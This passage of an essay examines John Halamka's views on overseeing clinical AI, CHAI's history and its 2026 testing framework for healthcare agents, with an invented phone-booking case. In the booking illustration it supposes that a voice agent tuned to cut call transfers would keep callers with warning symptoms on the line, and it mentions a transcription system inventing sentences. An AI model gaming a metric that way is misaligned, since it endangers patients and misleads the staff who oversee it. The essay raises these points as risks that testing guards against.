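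Halamka and Cerrato do not want clinicians and hospitals to be solely responsible for oversight. They cite an analysis of almost 700 AI devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration, only six of which had data from randomised trials. They argue that without a national baseline, each health system builds its own framework, which harms patients by leaving gaps and delaying useful tools. They want regulation to cover some of this work, but they do not specify which part or suggest that developers should share the liability.

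Diaz (2026), in *Mayo AI chief*, reported that Mayo's chief AI officer had found that clinical AI cost far more to maintain than expected. A small hospital would have less money for the same work.

Two of Halamka's examples show how hard it can be for a clinician to exercise the responsibility he assigns. One, which the oversight column took from Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, happened at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An AI alert flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway, and he refused.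 A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Halamka and Cerrato use the case to show that software cannot match clinical experience. The case also shows that having people nearby is not enough to prevent mistakes. The charge nurse was a human in the loop but still ordered Hart to follow the alert. The patient avoided the fluids because Hart defied a colleague with more authority and a doctor happened to be within earshot. If an agent had placed the order itself, the staff would have had to notice and cancel it.

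The case is limited as evidence because it is mainly Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on it except to say that AI supports but does not supersede its staff's judgement. The system issued an alert and was not an agent. The case happened a few years before the magazine published its report, which AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) dates to 17 February 2026, yet the column offers it as a sign that providers "are starting" to press staff to follow AI. The column also appears to credit Hart with a remark about humans having five senses that came from Elven Mitchell, a nurse in California.

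Halamka's other example comes from a meeting in Dublin. He told KFF that heads of radiology departments from around the world said there that they hated AI. He asked listeners to imagine software whose positive findings are right 95% of the time. For the other 5%, the radiologist has to document the disagreement in case of a lawsuit, and the department heads complained that this took more time than the good advice was worth.

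For that to be true of time alone, recording one disagreement would have to take more than 19 times as long as one correct finding saves, because there are 19 correct findings for each wrong one. If a correct finding saves 30 seconds, recording a disagreement would have to take more than nine and a half minutes. Halamka gave no measurements, and this calculation leaves out any benefit to a patient whose cancer the software finds.

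He blames a culture in which people forgive doctors' errors but not a machine's. The paperwork is also a practical problem, because a radiologist who agrees with the software avoids it and so has an incentive to agree even when in doubt. A hospital that wants independent judgement could make disagreement as quick to record as agreement.

### The case against constant review

The consultancy BCG told health-system leaders in 2026 that the most valuable AI in healthcare "won't always have a human in the loop". If a doctor must approve every action, the number of doctors still limits how many patients can be treated. BCG expects easier access to make this worse, because people who would have waited or gone without care will seek it. It wants AI to triage, diagnose, monitor and follow up some patients without a doctor's approval. BCG sells advice on this kind of change, and its article gives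 no data on patient outcomes.

Some systems are already moving in that direction. Scientific American reported that a pilot in Utah uses a chatbot with agentic abilities to renew prescriptions, although physicians' associations objected to the loss of human oversight. At Mount Sinai in New York, an agent called Sofiya calls patients before heart procedures. The unit's director said it had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about nine hours a week. Denash Forbes, a Mount Sinai nurse, testified to the city council that nurses still had to check its work, so the real saving is smaller if the 200 hours don't account for that checking.

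Halamka concedes a good deal to BCG in his argument about the workforce. He told KFF that ageing societies would need kinds of AI that included autonomous care. He also compared himself with an algorithm, using a score for how well each tells sick patients from healthy ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. He said that if he scored 0.6 and the algorithm 0.8, a patient would probably want the algorithm. With those hypothetical scores, letting him overrule the algorithm whenever they disagreed could make the results worse.

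BCG recommends autonomy only where it is clinically and legally workable, which is close to Halamka's rule. They differ mainly on where to start. BCG would have hospitals first define where they need a person, while Mayo keeps a person nearby almost everywhere. Halamka has not said what evidence would persuade Mayo to remove that person, even from a harmless task such as advising someone to eat more vegetables.

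## Does the assurance framework he helped to build work for agents?

The assurance framework Halamka helped to build works only partly for agents. It tests how a model performs on a defined task, but an agent's safety also depends on which software it can reach and what it does there. CHAI issued guidance on those matters in July 2026. The guidance covers many of the dangers Halamka has described, but few of its tests have an agreed pass mark, and no hospital has to follow it.

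### From the blueprint to the Joint Commission

Halamka co-founded CHAI in the spring of 2022. In April 2023 it published a 24-page blueprint for trustworthy AI in healthcare. Experts from hospitals, universities and technology companies wrote the blueprint, and several federal agencies observed. Halamka told 24x7, a trade magazine for managers of hospital equipment, that no single organisation could combat algorithmic bias.

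In December 2023 CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of assurance laboratories to check whether AI products were safe, fair and effective. The following March, CHAI (2024) named Brian Anderson its first chief executive and Halamka the first chair of its board. Halamka still appears to hold the post. Southwick described him as chairman in February 2025, and the host of the KFF interview called him "a chair" of the coalition in May 2026.

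The plan for a national network collapsed around the start of 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's early 2026 investigation, *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Anderson had come to believe that hospitals needed more help monitoring the tools they already used than choosing new ones, and he now calls the laboratories a misstep. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

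CHAI turned to written guidance instead. In September 2025 CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued recommendations on AI policies, local testing and monitoring. Pennic (2025) reported in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release First-Ever Guidance for Responsible AI in Healthcare* that the commission also planned a voluntary certification for its more than 22,000 accredited and certified organisations. In 2026 CHAI followed with playbooks on how to run an AI programme.

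### Malpractice and the standard of care

Halamka wants such guidance partly for legal reasons. He told KFF that malpractice depends on whether the doctor departed from the community standard of care, not on whether the outcome was bad. When CHAI began, there was no such standard for AI, so a hospital could not show that it had tested an algorithm properly. He wanted government, universities and industry to agree on what was good enough, so that each hospital would not have to invent its own tests.

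A standard of care can also oblige doctors to use AI. At the ViVE conference in February 2025, an interviewer asked Halamka whether failing to use AI might one day count as malpractice, and he replied, "Absolutely." He gave the example of a Mayo algorithm that he said detects pancreatic cancer on scans an average of two years before a radiologist can see it. He expects such tools to become the standard of care within a few years.

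The prediction is plausible for a diagnostic algorithm that many hospitals have tested and adopted. It is harder to apply to agents, because their tasks and permissions differ between hospitals and there is no agreed way to test them.

### Data cards, model cards and surveillance

Halamka explained CHAI's main tools to KFF with examples from predictive AI. He imagined Mayo building an algorithm from the data of 10 million patients in Minnesota, many of them Scandinavian Lutherans, and a hospital in rural Georgia then using it. A data card summarises whose data a developer used to train a model, so the Georgia hospital could see that its patients were poorly represented, but not whether the algorithm worked for them.

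A model card helps with that because it reports performance in different groups of patients. Halamka recalled that Microsoft once bought software from MedStar, a hospital group in Washington, and moved its algorithms from well-insured patients to a clinic six blocks away, where most patients were on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. He said the algorithms did not work there at all. With a good model card, a hospital can keep a tool and restrict its use, as Mayo does with the cardiology algorithm it uses only for patients with a body mass index below 31.

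Even an accurate card can go out of date. In January 2020 Mayo began building an algorithm to identify who could benefit from remote care. By the time Mayo deployed it in March, COVID had raised the share of patients using telemedicine from 3% to 93%, by Halamka's figures, and he called the algorithm "completely useless". He therefore wants hospitals to treat AI like a drug and carry out post-market surveillance, recording its benefits and harms in use and adjusting it when conditions change.

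Surveillance works well for agents, because staff can count wrong bookings whatever the cause. Model cards work less well, because the language model inside an agent has learned from a vast body of text that does not describe any defined group of patients. A card can report how often the agent succeeded in testing, but that result may no longer apply once a hospital gives the agent access to another program, which changes what the agent can do.

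Halamka has not explained how he would adapt the cards to agents. He told KFF that generative AI needs a score for every answer, because the same prompt can produce different answers. He imagined software that would check each answer against a structured map of medical knowledge, but admitted this was speculative. Such a score might catch a wrong drug dose, but it would not catch an agent booking Mrs Lee's echocardiogram for the wrong day, because the right day is not in the medical literature.

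### The 2026 guide for agents

On 29 July, CHAI (2026) released a best-practice guide and a testing framework for agents, both written by a work group. CHAI's *Use Case Work Groups* (2026) lists eight leads, seven from companies such as Elsevier and Innovaccer and one from Duke. The contributors CHAI thanks do not include Halamka or anyone else listed as working at Mayo, so the guide is not evidence of his views.

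CHAI's *Agentic AI* sets out the framework's scope. It covers agents that use tools over several steps, keep a memory, work with the EHR or carry out tasks in a workflow, and excludes chatbots that do not act on other systems. This scope is close to Halamka's 2026 definition but adds memory. It also excludes static predictive models, the kind of AI for which he has explained his own process.

The guide builds on two open protocols. MCP connects agents to tools and data, and A2A lets agents communicate with one another. Neither was designed for healthcare, so the work group proposes additions, including a record of the patient's consent that travels with the data. Each time an agent calls a program or hands work to another agent, it passes on what the patient agreed to and why it needs the data. Agents later in the chain must refuse any work the patient did not agree to.

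Before an agent's output enters the EHR, an identified person has to attest to it, and the system must mark which data the agent added or changed. Halamka praised this kind of signature in nursing documentation, and the framework makes it a general rule. The framework also measures how many sessions leave a complete log, including every use of a program, every transfer to staff and the final result. With such a log, staff could trace a wrong booking to the step where the agent misread the date.

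Testing an agent is harder than testing a predictive model because there may be several correct ways to do a task. CHAI suggests that experts review the steps the agent plans to take or compare them with a set of acceptable plans. When developers can specify every step in advance, the work group often prefers a fixed, validated routine to an agent.

Such review is useful only for agents that reviewers know about. The work group heard of one health system where staff had used approved low-code software to build about three times as many agents as there were formally reviewed use cases. The ratio suggests that staff can build agents faster than a committee can examine them, a problem Mayo's approval process would also face if its staff had similar tools. It does not prove that two-thirds of the agents had escaped review, because a single use case might cover several agents.

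Several of the dozens of measures in CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* bear directly on Halamka's worries. To measure automation bias, for instance, testers can plant wrong recommendations and count how many the staff accept. A hospital that relies on a human nearby to catch errors could use this test to find out how much protection that person provides.

Other measures address his complaint that a model may be brilliant one minute and produce nonsense the next. The framework cites Mehta's finding that an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight runs. If each run had an independent 60% chance of success, the rate would fall to less than 2%. The 25% figure suggests that the agent handles some tasks dependably and often fails at others, so a hospital could find the dependable ones through repeated testing.

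Many of the measures have no validated threshold, and CHAI tells hospitals to set their own. Some reference scores come from old models. One is the 70% success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 300 tasks in a simulated record system. CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* acknowledges that much of the research used simulations or early prototypes and that data on real-world outcomes are scarce.

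The framework also has gaps in coverage. One version of CHAI's map of the framework marked 32 gaps and had no measures specific to how agents interpret health data or hand information to people and other agents. A later version covers ten kinds of risk, up from six, and still marks gaps.

### An illustration: booking by phone

In this invented case, 78-year-old Mrs Lee rings her clinic to rebook an echocardiogram she missed. An AI agent answers, asks for her name and date of birth, finds the order and offers her a slot in three weeks. She accepts, and mentions that she has been too breathless to lie flat since Sunday.

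The data card shows that the developer trained the agent's speech software mostly on younger callers. The model card shows that the agent books the right appointment in 97% of calls overall but only 90% of calls from people over 75. The clinic therefore has good reason to send older callers to a person, or at least to have the agent read every detail back to them.

The clinic can't learn from either card what will happen when Mrs Lee mentions her breathing. Breathlessness on lying flat can be a sign of heart failure, so three weeks may be too long to wait. If the agent books the slot without telling the staff about the symptom, the call would still pass a test of booking accuracy. CHAI's framework includes a measure of omissions, and the unreported symptom would count as an error on it.

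The guide also says that a voice agent must always pass the call to a person when a caller mentions a clinical warning sign, and that nobody may tune this behaviour to improve other results. To see why, suppose the agent transfers 20 of every 100 calls. Clinic policy requires 5 of those transfers, 9 involve symptoms or real uncertainty, and 6 are simple bookings that the agent should have handled. CHAI would count only those 6 as failures. If a manager rewarded the developer for cutting all 20, the developer would have an incentive to make the agent keep callers like Mrs Lee on the line.

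Before the clinic switches the agent on, its schedulers can review the plans the agent proposes for sample calls. They might accept both a plan that finds the order before searching for slots and one that does the reverse. They would reject a plan that books the slot before checking the caller's identity, even if the caller turned out to be Mrs Lee.

Mrs Lee consented only to a booking, so if the clinic's software passes the recording after the call to another agent that studies callers for marketing, that agent has to decline it. The attestation rule is harder to apply. If an appointment counts as output entering the EHR, a clerk must approve every booking, and the clinic loses much of the time it hoped to save. Otherwise, the agent can fill the schedule with mistakes before anyone checks it.

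### Objections to CHAI

Critics have long accused CHAI of serving its larger members. The venture-capital firm a16z argued that the coalition would let big technology companies control which AI products reached the market. According to slides CHAI used in January 2026, 75% of its members were from industry, and 24% of those, or about 18% of all members, were start-ups. Fierce Healthcare found that Mayo and three other founding health systems had pledged $1.25 million. One start-up said that some companies shared revenue with CHAI instead of paying a fee.

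Anderson has replied that CHAI's 3,000 members include start-ups and smaller providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025). But the membership doesn't show who makes the decisions. Companies that build agents know how those agents fail in practice, so it makes sense for them to help write the tests, but they also benefit if their own products can pass.

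Federal officials took up the complaint in October 2025. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, who led the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote in a Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, that the Biden administration had given CHAI and its backers the power to regulate and stifle start-ups. On 8 October the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., warned of a "regulatory cartel". Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the attacks.

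The officials had a point about CHAI's closeness to the previous administration. Two federal officials sat on its board as non-voting members until July 2024, and one of them, Micky Tripathi, now oversees the introduction of AI at Mayo. But CHAI had no power to regulate anyone. O'Neill himself had told Politico this, according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review, and Anderson wrote to members that CHAI "has no regulatory mission or role".

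Halamka's malpractice argument makes that reply less reassuring. If CHAI's guidance became the community standard of care, CHAI would have considerable influence over the market without any formal authority. Lawyers could cite the guidance against a hospital that ignored it, and hospitals might then avoid start-ups that did not follow it.

Other critics think CHAI has done too little. An unnamed executive who worked closely with it told Fierce Healthcare that it had "thus far failed to deliver". Anderson answers that CHAI changed course because its members wanted something else. But written guidance does not replace the outside check on developers' claims that the laboratories would have given hospitals.

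Small hospitals have a more practical objection. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary on the Joint Commission document, hospitals will need governance structures, monitoring dashboards and incident reporting, and must work out many details themselves. For example, the document advises notifying patients "when appropriate", so each clinic must decide whether to tell patients that they are speaking to software.

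CHAI responds by providing free material. A presentation from CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York, describes CHAI's worksheets and checklists as ready to use and scaled to small organisations. A clinic that uses them doesn't have to write its own policy, but someone still has to read the agent's logs.

Halamka proposes that large institutions do the testing. He told KFF that Mayo assesses products and recommends suitable ones to about 50 affiliates, most of them community hospitals. This would spare the affiliates a lot of work, but his own Minnesota and Georgia example shows why they would still have to test each product on their own patients.

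### His case for regulation

Halamka does not think self-regulation is enough. In their August 2026 column, he and Cerrato quote Paolo Benanti, an Italian professor of ethics, who wrote that "those profiting from AI cannot be its main ethical regulators". O'Neill and Makary had made almost the same argument against CHAI when they asked why the government would leave regulation to companies that profit from AI. Halamka and Cerrato do not discuss how Benanti's principle applies to CHAI, which Halamka chairs.

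Its main evidence is the analysis in which Lin and colleagues found so few randomised trials of FDA-cleared AI devices. They also found that only three of the devices had reported patient outcomes and that 28.2% had undergone a safety assessment before going on sale. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an older one. The older product may have had little clinical testing, so small risks can build up from one generation to the next.

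The developers of more than 95% of the cleared devices had not reported the demographics of the people whose data went into the algorithm. Data cards contain this information, and its absence is a strong argument for making them compulsory, because hospitals cannot use cards that developers don't publish.

Halamka and Cerrato also cite a review of a public database with more than 1,900 AI incidents since 2008, over 100 of them in healthcare. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from those numbers without knowing how often people used the systems. One incident involved Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, which sometimes produced whole sentences that nobody had spoken. A phone agent that relied on such a transcript could cancel an appointment the caller wanted to keep.

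The column is about AI in general and does not mention agents. Stricter FDA rules for devices would not cover many agents, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative support, including appointment schedules, from the definition of a medical device. The rules Halamka wants would therefore have to go beyond the FDA's current authority to cover Mrs Lee's call.

Some states have begun to set up sandboxes, programmes for testing AI under supervision, without waiting for federal rules. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, reported on 2 December that Anderson considers the industry's biggest obstacle to be a lack of proof that the tools work, rather than policy. Halamka's figures on FDA devices support Anderson's view that proof is missing, but they also suggest that many companies will not produce it unless a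 regulator or a customer insists.
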